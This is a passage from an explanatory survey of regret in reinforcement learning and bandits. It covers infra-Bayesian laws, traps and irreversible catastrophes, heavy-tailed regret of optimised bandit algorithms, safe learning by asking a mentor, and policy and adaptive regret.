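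In one application, Appel and Kosoy study episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, in which each law gives a set of possible next states and rewards. Regret over T episodes is at most H√(S³AT), up to constants and logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). In the other application, a linear bandit problem from Kosoy's earlier work, they reduce the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from quadratic to linear.

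The first improvement matters only in very long runs. With ten states, two actions and episodes of ten steps, the new bound drops below the largest possible regret only after about 200,000 episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. If the rewards are on the same scale, it becomes tighter than the earlier bound only after about 20 million episodes. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any efficient algorithm achieves √T growth in this setting. Their result shows that learning from laws doesn't require an impossible amount of data in these problems, but it doesn't provide a practical method.

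### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a working agent for simple problems without states. The agent scores each policy by the lowest value it receives from a finite set of evaluators. Each evaluator consists of a probability distribution, a scale and an offset. The offset records the value of outcomes that observations have ruled out, so that new information doesn't lead the agent to abandon a plan that already allowed for it. With only one evaluator, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, which the researchers confirmed in four bandit problems.

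Aryal and colleagues then gave the agent two arms whose chances of giving a reward could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per step. Its ordinary regret can be as high as 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chooses the first arm. The test shows little advantage over Bayesian methods, because the Bayesian agents in it were certain of one extreme case or another. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

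The infra-Bayesian agent would have kept choosing the second arm even if the first had paid more every time. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct because an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive. The agent had only one law, so it had nothing to learn. If its class had also included a law under which the first arm always pays with probability at least 0.6, low regret against both laws would have required it to exploit the first arm whenever that law was true.

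The main experiment was a *trap bandit*. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to find out which was which. In risky worlds, but not safe ones, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to this and prepared for the worse case. The table reports ordinary regret, not regret against a law.

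| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
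| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but only as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent.

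The figures imply that runs lasted 100 steps and that each pull of the trapped arm had an expected loss of 9.6. In a safe world, each pull of the poorer arm lost 0.4 compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 therefore means that it chose the poorer arm on 99 of the 100 steps. It stayed cautious because it had no law under which the better arm was known to be safe. Aryal and colleagues note that their regret bounds remain linear, unlike those that Appel and Kosoy prove for regret against laws. The two results are compatible because an agent can match the best guarantee under a law that permits both kinds of world and still lose 0.4 at every step compared with an agent that knows the world is safe.

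With these payoffs, an agent that knows which arm gives the higher reward should avoid it if the probability of a risky world is above 4 per cent. The Bayesian agents with the wrong prior put that probability at 1 per cent, but 5 per cent would have been enough to make them cautious. The comparison does show the risk of confident priors. It doesn't test whether infra-Bayesianism copes with environments the agent can't model, because the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world and lacked only their probabilities.

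### How much of the unforeseen a law can cover

Laws are most useful for what the agent can observe but can't model. In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor treats a patient with three possible symptoms. Studies have partly established how two of them depend on the treatment, but nobody understands how the third depends on the patient's history. A law can describe the first two and leave the third open. Appel and Kosoy similarly suggest that a household robot could use fixed probabilities for objects and sets of probabilities for people. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory posts, describes how an agent can merge many detailed states into a few coarse ones and still have a guarantee about its performance in the full environment.

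The value of such a guarantee depends on the best true law in the class. In the earlier example, the bird's three levers release seeds in rotation, each on every third step. If the bird's class contains only infra-bandits, any minimum chance of seeds from a lever must hold at every step. Each lever gives nothing on two steps out of three, so no true law in the class guarantees any seeds. A law with three hidden states could describe the rhythm of lever 1 and leave the other levers unspecified, which would guarantee 33 helpings over 99 steps. A law that described all three levers would guarantee 99. The bird can therefore exploit a regularity without modelling the rest of its cage, but only if its class contains a law that describes that regularity.

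Kosoy and Matolcsi disagree about whether a tractable class of laws could contain enough useful ones. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable, and cites deep learning's success across many fields as evidence that simple algorithms can learn a wide variety of things. Matolcsi thinks the current guarantees are weak and doubts that theory can settle which laws a realistic agent would need. The examples so far support Matolcsi's caution, since someone who already knew the pattern chose the law that described it.

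A law can also stop being true. If lever 1 breaks, the bird loses the guarantee based on its rhythm and must rely on any weaker laws that still hold. A law that specifies less is less likely to fail, but it also provides a lower guarantee.

Laws don't help with situations that the agent can't express. If the doctor has no way to record a fourth symptom, a law about the other three can't cover it. Ordinary regret can count the seeds that the bird misses behind the hatch at the back of its cage. Regret against a law about the levers doesn't count them, because it compares the bird only with the best result that the levers can guarantee. A bird that achieves that result has no regret, however many seeds are behind the hatch.

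## Whether low regret rules out irreversible and rare disasters

An agent may be unable to achieve low regret even if it knows exactly which environments are possible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows this with two environments. In environment 1, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action b once sends the agent to a state where it gets no reward for the rest of the run. Environment 2 is the same with the two actions swapped.

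Let p be the probability that a policy begins with action a. The agent has observed nothing yet, so p is the same in both environments. In environment 1, beginning with b loses all T units of reward, so the policy's regret is at least (1 − p)T. In environment 2, its regret is at least pT. These two bounds add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in one of the environments. An agent that flips a coin and then repeats whichever action it chose has a regret of exactly T/2 in both, so T/2 is the lowest possible worst-case regret.

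Experimenting doesn't help, because the only experiment that could distinguish the environments may ruin the agent. A prior improves only the average regret. An agent that is 99 per cent sure it is in environment 1 will take action a, which gives it a Bayesian regret of 0.01T, but it still loses everything if it is in environment 2.

### How the usual guarantees exclude traps

Theorems that guarantee sublinear regret assume that the agent can't get permanently trapped. The regret bound that Jaksch and colleagues proved for their algorithm, UCRL2, is proportional to the environment's diameter, which is infinite if the environment contains a trap the agent can't leave. Many other theorems assume that the environment resets between episodes.

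Kosoy notes that some researchers get the effect of a reset by changing the definition of regret. In each episode, they compare the agent with a policy that behaved as the agent did in all earlier episodes and acts optimally only in the current one. Under this definition, an agent that has already ruined itself adds no more regret. The summed value gap has the same flaw. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind, over a general enough class, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

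Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use a broader condition called recoverability. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the value lost by the late switch goes to zero as t grows:

sup over π of | E under π∗ of V∗(hₜ) − E under π of V∗(hₜ) | → 0,

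where hₜ is the history up to step t, π∗ is the best policy and V∗ is the best achievable discounted value from there on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Discounting affects how demanding the recoverability condition is. Suppose the worst an agent can do is end up ten steps away from a place that gives a reward of 1 per step, with no reward on the way back. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses 65 per cent of the value of its future by walking back, however late this happens, so the environment isn't recoverable. Leike and colleagues suggest a schedule that weights step t by e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the agent more patient over time. The loss from the same walk is then about 39 per cent at step 100, 5 per cent at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step one million.

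"Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments" proves that, with a suitable discount schedule, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of a countable class. Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret, because discounting makes it short-sighted. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 prefers a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards to 0.4 per step for ever, which has a discounted value of only 0.8. After 1,000 steps, its undiscounted regret is 399.

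### Optimal from inside the trap

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker goal that needs no such assumption. A policy π is asymptotically optimal if

V∗(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t grows,

in every environment of the class. Both values start from the agent's current situation, so the comparison leaves out whatever the agent has already thrown away. The agent that flips a coin in Kosoy's example meets this standard from step 2 onwards in both environments. Half the time it is sitting in a state where it will never earn anything, but no policy could do better from there.

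Leike and colleagues acknowledge that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and even pushes the agent into them, because any trap might hide a large reward. They left open whether an agent could be *strongly* asymptotically optimal, which requires the gap to go to zero with probability 1. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent that meets this requirement in every computable environment, provided it looks only a bounded distance ahead. The more this agent expects to learn from an exploratory expedition, the more likely it is to go on it.

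In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an asymptotically optimal agent in a dangerous world ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

The main step of the proof shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose a robot keeps passing a cliff edge but, after some number of jumps, never jumps again. Now suppose a second environment is identical except that the next jump brings the maximum reward forever. The robot never takes that jump, so it observes the same things and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it misses the maximum reward every time it passes the cliff, so the gap between its value and the best achievable value never shrinks to zero. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers every computable environment, so the robot must jump infinitely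 often.

If each jump has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving is at most 37 per cent after 100 jumps and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. The robot can avoid eventual destruction only if, from some point on, it never again has a recognisable chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because it would mean a huge loss of abilities for an advanced agent in the real world. They note that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction.

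One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An agent that must be asymptotically optimal has to find the answer to such questions.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the agent's guarantee covers all computable environments, so the agent can't rule any of them out in advance. The second is that the real environment has no "heaven", meaning a course of action whose value approaches the maximum, because an agent that had found one could stop exploring. The best-known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even if there is a heaven. For agents whose value gap goes to zero only on average over time, the conclusion is slightly weaker and covers only opportunities that keep arising at some minimum frequency.

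The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, so it implies little about an agent that will run for a month. A designer can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by excluding environments in which jumping off a cliff leads to paradise. But the designer must then know in advance which experiments are pointless, and the guarantee no longer covers every computable environment.

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent. Action 0 always earns 1/2. Action 1 either earns nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or never earns anything. With their prior and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should try action 1 at the start, since a policy that does so has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes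 99 per cent sure that action 1 will never pay. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so it never tries action 1 again.

Cohen and colleagues consider giving up reasonable, given what happens to agents that never do. But an agent that gives up can't have low regret in every environment it considers possible. If action 1 starts to yield reward at step 101, the agent loses 1/2 at every step from then on.

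### Ruin inside an average

Even when low regret is achievable, it may be an average that includes some complete failures. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, each worth at most 1. One agent loses 0.01 at every step. Another loses nothing in 99% of runs and everything in the remaining 1%. Both have an expected regret of 10, but if 1,000 agents of each kind do one run, about ten of the second kind will fail completely and none of the first kind will fail badly.

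One could reply that the two agents really are equally good if the reward measures everything that matters, and that a designer who dreads ruin should give it a lower reward. This is right in principle, but it weakens the guarantees. Most regret bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1, so ruin can't cost more than the rest of the run. If a failure could kill bystanders and the designer gives it a reward of −1,000,000, a bound of √T has to grow by the same factor. Over 1,000 steps it becomes about 32 million, which leaves room for 31 such failures. (The trap bandit experiment used a milder penalty of this kind.)

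Low expected regret puts some limit on rare failures. If regret can't be negative, Markov's inequality says that the chance of regret reaching x is at most the expected regret divided by x. With an expected regret of 10, the chance of losing all 1,000 units is at most 1 per cent, and the agent in the example is exactly at that limit. One might expect real algorithms to do much better.

### The heavy tail of optimised algorithms

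In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) found that the algorithms with the lowest expected regret come close to the limit. They studied ordinary bandits, which have no traps. They measured regret by adding up the average loss from each choice of a worse arm, which leaves out luck in the rewards.

In a bandit, the lowest expected regret a learner can reliably achieve grows as log T. Lai and Robbins established in 1985 how small the constant in front can be. An algorithm is *optimised* if it attains that constant. Fan and Glynn proved that for many kinds of reward, including normally distributed ones, every optimised algorithm has

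P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x,

for x from a small power of T up to a fixed share of T. The symbol ≈ here means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that approaches 1, so the result fixes the power of x but not the constants. The chance of losing a fixed share of all the reward falls only about as fast as 1/T.

Large losses happen when the best arm has bad luck early on. The algorithm takes it for a poor arm, rarely tries it again, and so is slow to discover the mistake. Suppose the best arm pays 1 on average and the other 0.5, with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. If the best arm has averaged m so far, with m below 0.5, an optimised algorithm will try it only about

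n = 2 log T / (0.5 − m)²

times in T steps. The chance that n rewards from an arm with mean 1 average only m is about e^(−n(1 − m)²/2). Substituting for n gives

T^(−k), where k = ((1 − m)/(0.5 − m))².

The value of k is 4 when m = 0, 1.78 when m = −1, and 1.10 when m = −10. The worse the early rewards, the fewer of them it takes to keep the algorithm away from the best arm, so a large loss is most likely to come from a very small number of terrible results. The opposite mistake, overrating the poor arm, almost never lasts, because the algorithm keeps pulling that arm and would have to keep getting unusually high rewards from it for most of the run.

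Rewards that are either 0 or 1 make the tail of the regret distribution lighter, because a single reward can't be worse than 0. If a bird's two levers give a reward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the chance that KL-UCB, a standard optimised algorithm, has regret above x falls roughly as x^(−3.3). With probabilities of 0.52 and 0.5, the exponent is −1.06, which is again close to the worst case.

Expected regret grows as log T, but for normally distributed rewards, the expected square of regret grows nearly as fast as T, which is much faster than (log T)². Rare runs with large losses account for most of the expected square.

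### Wrong assumptions about the noise

KL-UCB chooses the arm whose mean could plausibly be highest given the results so far. What counts as plausible depends on how noisy the designer assumes the rewards are. Fan and Glynn show that if the assumed variance is σ² and the true variance is σ₀², the chance of regret above x falls as x^(−σ²/σ₀²).

If the true variance is larger than assumed, this power is above −1 and expected regret is no longer logarithmic. It grows at least roughly as T^0.2 when the true variance is 1.25 times the assumed variance, as √T when it is twice the assumed variance, and as T^0.75 when it is four times.

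Correct assumptions about individual rewards aren't enough either if the rewards come in runs. In one of the paper's examples, the best arm succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the next best 76 per cent. With independent rewards, the power is −1.13. In the version with runs, the best arm succeeds with probability 0.875 after a success and 0.5 after a failure, which still averages 80 per cent, and the other arm's rewards may also come in runs. The power is then −0.49, so expected regret grows faster than any power of log T.

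The algorithms are fragile because they are so well adapted to their hypothesis class. They explore as little as possible, which works only if the class is exactly right.

### What a lighter tail costs

Fan and Glynn propose exploring more. Their modified KL-UCB widens its range of plausible means as if each result carried only 1/(1 + b) as much information. Large losses then become rarer, and the chance of a loss above x falls at least as fast as x^(−(1 + b)). Expected regret rises by a factor of 1 + b, and they prove that no algorithm can achieve such a tail in every bandit of the class with a smaller increase. The extra exploration also protects against wrong assumptions. For normally distributed rewards, expected regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed one.

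This seems worthwhile. In the example with means of 1 and 0.5, setting b = 1 raises the expected regret after 10,000 steps from about 37, for an optimised algorithm, to about 74. Ignoring constants, it lowers the chance of losing a large share of the reward from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million.

*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) examines how much further expected regret can be traded for a lighter tail. Simchi-Levi and co-authors had shown earlier that an algorithm whose expected regret grows only logarithmically in each bandit always has a heavy tail. But an algorithm whose worst-case regret over all bandits is about √T can have a light tail.

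The 2023 paper covers the cases in between. Suppose the designer allows expected regret in each particular bandit to grow as T^β, for some β up to 1/2. The lowest achievable probability of losing a fixed share of the total reward is then about e^(−T^β), ignoring constants and logarithms. For T = 10,000 and β = 1/2, this is e^(−100), which is negligible. However, regret in easy bandits is then on the order of 100, compared with on the order of 9 for an optimised algorithm.

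An algorithm can also make large regret less likely if it is given the horizon T in advance. In one bandit problem, an algorithm given T can limit the probability of regret well above T^β to about e^(−T^β). Without T, the lowest achievable probability of regret above x is about e^(−x^β). With T = 10,000 and β = 1/2, the probability of regret above 400 is about e^(−100) if the algorithm is given T and e^(−20) if it isn't.

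An agent can therefore achieve low expected regret without gambling. The danger comes from trying to reduce expected regret by the last constant factor. But these results all concern bandits, where the agent can correct any mistake by pulling a different lever. Extra exploration doesn't help when pulling one of the levers does harm that the agent can't undo.

### Asking an advisor

The pair of environments at the start of this section becomes easy if the agent can ask someone a single question about the first action, because it can learn from the answer which environment it is in. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning generalizes this method. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates the choice to an advisor, whose action it then observes.

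In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a long-term optimal action with a probability above some ε. This standard is modest in some ways. In a bandit without traps, an advisor who picks levers at random meets it, so an agent that always delegated could have linear regret. To guarantee low regret, the agent has to learn to do better than its advisor.

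The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It chooses its policy by Thompson sampling and resamples from time to time. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent also drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, which leaves a small risk of dropping the true one.

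Kosoy measures ordinary total regret from the start of the run, discounted by γ per step and multiplied by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1. The environments never reset and may contain traps. As γ approaches 1, regret shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). With an effective horizon of 100 million steps, these factors are 0.01 and 100.

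The other factors in the bound are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound on regret falls below 1 only when the effective horizon exceeds about 28 million steps, even if the unspecified constant is 1 and mistakes outside traps cause no loss.

The assumption about the advisor is also stronger than it looks when a disaster is already approaching. If every step of delay carries some risk of permanent loss, an advisor who hesitates reduces long-term value. To meet the first condition, the advisor would have to know the right response immediately, which may be what people want the agent to find out.

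Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, called Mentee, which can learn in any computable environment. Mentee leaves all exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy, the more often it asks the mentor to choose the action. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. The theorem requires the mentor's policy to be among those Mentee considers, and Mentee can look only a bounded distance ahead. The mentor needn't be an expert, but users have to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they fear. In a simple environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

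### Avoiding catastrophe as the objective

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, change what the agent maximises. Let μₜ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these numbers, and regret is

(μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T for the mentor) − (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T for the agent).

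Because the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step are multiplied rather than averaged, an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Regret here is the difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of surviving all T steps. It can never exceed 1, so every agent has sublinear regret. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to go to zero as T grows, while the number of questions the agent asks the mentor grows more slowly than T. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

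The paper assumes that the mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. If the agent does in situation x what the mentor did in situation x′, it adds at most L times the distance between x and x′ to the risk. Even with this assumption, the paper proves that any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than T has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

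The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 questions and L = 1. The agent has to guess in at least nine sections in ten, and is wrong at about 45 per cent of all steps. The average risk from a wrong guess is only 1 in 40,000, but over the whole run these risks reduce the agent's chance of survival to roughly 1 in 80,000.

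A positive result holds if the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough that it could be learned if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm has two parts. One part keeps a weight for each candidate policy and shifts weight away from those that don't match the mentor's answers, which limits how often the algorithm errs. The other part queries the mentor whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the proposed action, which limits how much harm each error can do.

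When a situation is a list of n numbers, the bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n + 1)) log T, and the number of questions grows at most roughly as T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)) log T. These rates are so slow that, even if all the other factors were 1, with one number per situation the limit on questions would fall below one per step only after about 24 million steps. With ten numbers, the regret bound would be uninformative until the run was longer than 10⁴¹ steps. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle under these assumptions, but it gives no usable safety margin for a robot.

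An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent that gets a single attempt in an environment with irreversible actions could have sublinear regret in ordinary reward while asking a sublinear number of questions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) showed that it could, under standard assumptions for online learning and if knowledge carries over between similar states. Their result covers infinitely many states, whereas Kosoy's needs a finite number. They suggest that it may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets.

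### Whether regret is still the right target

| Work | What the agent tries to maximise | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Discounted reward | Regret shrinks to zero as a share of the total, with few delegations | Finite list of hypotheses; advisor never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally |
| Cohen and colleagues | Discounted reward | Performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and deferring dies out | Bounded horizon; mentor's policy is among those considered |
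| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Total regret against the mentor goes to zero, with sublinear questions | Answers carry over to similar situations; mentor's policy comes from a learnable class |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Total reward | Sublinear regret and sublinear questions, without resets | Knowledge carries over to similar states; standard online-learning assumptions |

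All four replies still compare the agent with a better-informed policy, but they change what the agent can find out. This suggests that traps are a problem less for regret as a measure than for the hope of achieving low regret by trial and error.

Low total regret limits the chance of early ruin. Suppose the best policy earns 1 at every step and a ruined agent earns nothing. If an agent has probability p of ruin in the first half of a run of T steps, its regret is at least pT/2. An agent with regret of at most 1,000 over a million steps therefore has at most a 0.2 per cent chance of ruin in the first half.

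The same bound allows certain ruin near the end. An agent that acts perfectly until it destroys itself with 1,000 steps left also has a regret of 1,000. This may not matter for a machine whose owners plan to replace it anyway, but a patient's death in a surgical robot's last hour of service is as bad as one in its first. A bound on lost reward doesn't reflect this unless the reward for a death is low enough. The product of safety probabilities doesn't have this weakness, because a catastrophe at the last step reduces it as much as one at the first.

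A guarantee relative to a mentor also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe during the run, an agent with zero regret has the same 5 per cent chance. If the mentor is almost certain to fail eventually, low regret is trivial to achieve. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

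## Whether the comparison still makes sense when the world changes or reacts

A mentor is one of many policies we could compare an agent with, and the same behaviour can have large regret against one policy and none against another. Choosing a comparison policy is hardest when the environment changes over time or reacts to the agent, because it is then unclear what that policy would have faced.

Ben Recht gives a simple example in the blog post *Should Have Known Better* (2026). One player fixes a sequence of reds and blues in advance, and another guesses the colours one by one. Suppose the sequence has 50 reds and 50 blues in an unpredictable order, so that random guessing gets about 50 right. Someone who knew the whole sequence would get all 100 right, so the guesser's regret is about 50. If that person had to name the same colour every time, they would get only 50 right, and the guesser's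 regret would be about zero.

Recht writes that he finds this set-up confusing no matter how often he explains it. The real player can guess freely but lacks information, while the imagined player has all the information but may use only one colour. Regret can therefore be negative. If the colours alternate and the guesser notices, the guesser gets all 100 right and has a regret of −50. A random guesser facing the same sequence has zero regret but misses half the available points.

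Recht thinks the comparison makes more sense in a bandit with fixed probabilities. No policy can beat always pulling the best lever there, so restricting the comparison to a single lever doesn't leave out a better policy. A trial of two treatments is similar. Its regret comes from the patients who get the worse treatment during the trial and from the chance that the trial picks the wrong treatment.

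In a later post, *Arbitrary Geometry* (2026), Recht doubts that regret against an arbitrary opponent is useful on its own, but values it as a step in proofs. If a model has low regret on any sequence of examples, and the examples come from one fixed distribution, the model will predict new examples nearly as well as the best model of its type. Similar reasoning gives guarantees for stochastic optimisation. If both players in a repeated zero-sum game have low regret, their strategies approach an equilibrium, a result that underlies modern poker programs. Each of these conclusions requires a further assumption about where the data come from or how the opponent plays.

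Recht's *Calibrated Games* (2026) applies the same doubt to forecasting. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who gives a 50 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, and has no regret against the best constant forecast, without having noticed the pattern. Recht argues that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can use simple bookkeeping to do well on any scoring scheme fixed in advance. This objection doesn't apply to the theorems used to infer a world model from low regret, because they measure regret against the best policy for the agent's environment, which is a much stronger standard.

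### An opponent who responds

Regret against the best single action in hindsight is called external regret. It is calculated as if the environment would have behaved the same way had that action been played throughout. This assumption is reasonable for a sequence of colours fixed in advance, but much less so if the other player responds to the guesses.

An agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent always defects. Its partner cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's move from the previous round.

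| Policy | Total if the partner's moves stay as they were | Total if the partner responds |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 104 |
| Always cooperate | 4 | 400 |

Cooperating would have earned the agent almost nothing against the moves the partner actually made, so the agent's external regret is zero. But if the agent had cooperated from the start, the partner would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 296 more.

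Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call this second figure policy regret. Let fₜ be the loss at step t, which may depend on all the agent's actions up to then, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be those actions. Compared with the best single action y, the two measures are

external regret = E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)],

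policy regret = E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

In the first formula, the opponent reacts to the agent's real history even though the agent is playing y instead, which could never happen. In the second, the opponent reacts to y from the beginning. Total regret also works this way, since it uses the value of following the best policy from the first step, but it usually allows a much wider range of comparison policies.

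Arora and colleagues point out that an agent can lower its external regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose pulling a certain lever makes every lever give no reward on the next step. An agent that keeps pulling it will get nothing, but no other lever would have given a reward on those steps either, so its external regret stops growing.

Low policy regret is harder to achieve. Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. In their proof, the opponent identifies which of two actions the agent is more likely to choose first. If the agent starts with that action, the opponent imposes a loss of 1 on every later step, and otherwise it imposes no loss. Over 1,000 steps, the agent's expected loss is at least about 500, and it would have been zero had the agent always played the other action. External regret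 is zero throughout, because the agent's actions after the first step don't affect its loss. This is much the same trap as in Kosoy's pair of environments, where the agent lost everything by taking one wrong action at the start.

The problem is easier if the opponent remembers only the agent's last m actions. The agent can then repeat each action for a block of τ steps, with τ larger than m, and learn from the block's average loss. After the first m steps of a block, the opponent remembers only the current action and responds as if the agent had always played it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a block of 100 cooperative moves earns an average of at least 3.96, while a block of 100 defections earns at most 1.04, so the agent can learn that cooperation earns more.

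If an algorithm's external regret after J rounds is at most R(J), the block version has a policy regret of at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

With R(J) = √J, a memory of one step and a run of a million steps, blocks of 100 give a bound of 20,100, or about 2 per cent of the largest possible loss. The corresponding bound on external regret would be 1,000. Arora and colleagues note that limited memory does the same job as assuming that an environment allows quick recovery from mistakes. (Regret against a law handles a responsive environment differently, by comparing the agent with the best result that some policy could guarantee.)

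### Changes that don't depend on the agent

An environment may also change independently of the agent. Comparing the agent with the best single choice over the whole run can then favor slow adaptation. *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments* (Hazan and Seshadhri, 2009) gives an example. At each step, an agent picks a number between −1 and 1, and its loss is the squared distance from a target. The target is 1 for the first half of the run and −1 for the second. A standard method picks the average of all the targets so far.

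Over 1,000 steps, this method loses almost nothing in the first half. In the second half, its choice falls gradually from 1 to only about 0, for a loss of about 1,000. Choosing 0 throughout, the best fixed choice, also gives a loss of 1,000, so the method's external regret is less than 3. Yet an agent that switched to −1 halfway would have lost nothing after the switch.

Hazan and Seshadhri therefore propose *adaptive regret*, the largest regret over any unbroken interval, with a separate best choice for each interval:

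max over r ≤ s of [ Σ from t = r to s of fₜ(xₜ) − min over x of Σ from t = r to s of fₜ(x) ].

In the example, adaptive regret is about 1,000. Their algorithm keeps it low by starting new learners throughout the run, each of which ignores everything before its start. The algorithm gives more weight to the learners that are doing well and drops most of the others to save computation. For a class of problems that includes choosing investments, its adaptive regret grows only as (log T)². They tested the method on random selections from 50 stocks over 1,000 trading days, and its annual returns were one to two percentage points higher than those of the version that did not adapt.

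A bound on adaptive regret also limits regret against a policy that changes its choice k times, because that regret is the sum of the regret over the k + 1 intervals between changes. If the bound for each interval grows as (log T)², the total for a million steps and ten changes is about 2,100, ignoring constants. Adaptive regret is therefore well suited to an environment that changes abruptly but rarely.

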